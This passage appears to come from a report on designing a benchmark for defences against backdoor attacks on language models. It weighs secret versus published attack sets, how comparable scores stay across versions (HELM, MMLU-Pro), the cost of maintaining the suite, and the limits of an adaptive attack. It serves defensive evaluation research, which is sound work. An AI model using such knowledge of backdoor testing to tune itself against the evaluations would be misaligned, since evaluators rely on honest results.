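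Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Liang and colleagues published all of HELM's prompts and answers so that others could check them. Outside researchers needed access to the code to find the mistakes in published backdoor attacks. The organisers could keep each set of attacks secret for a year, then publish it and replace it with a new one.

Regular renewal, however, produces versions whose scores are not comparable. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, Xu and colleagues measured 52.4% accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model, while another leaderboard listed 36.5%. If a change of setup can shift scores this much, the organisers must rerun the older defences whenever they replace the attacks. For eight defences, that means repeating most of the 1,440 runs.

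Renewal also requires an organisation to maintain the suite. Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a living benchmark, with new scenarios and models added over time. The documentation in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* now refers users to a "Maintenance Mode Policy", which suggests that development has slowed or stopped. A federated suite would have fewer users and need more computing power for each result.

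The adaptive attack is the hardest part of the suite to tune a defence for, because the attackers start after the defence is finished. It also stays useful if the organisers cannot afford to renew the other nine attacks. But its result depends on the skill and budget of the team that designs it, so surviving it shows only that a defence withstood that team's attack.
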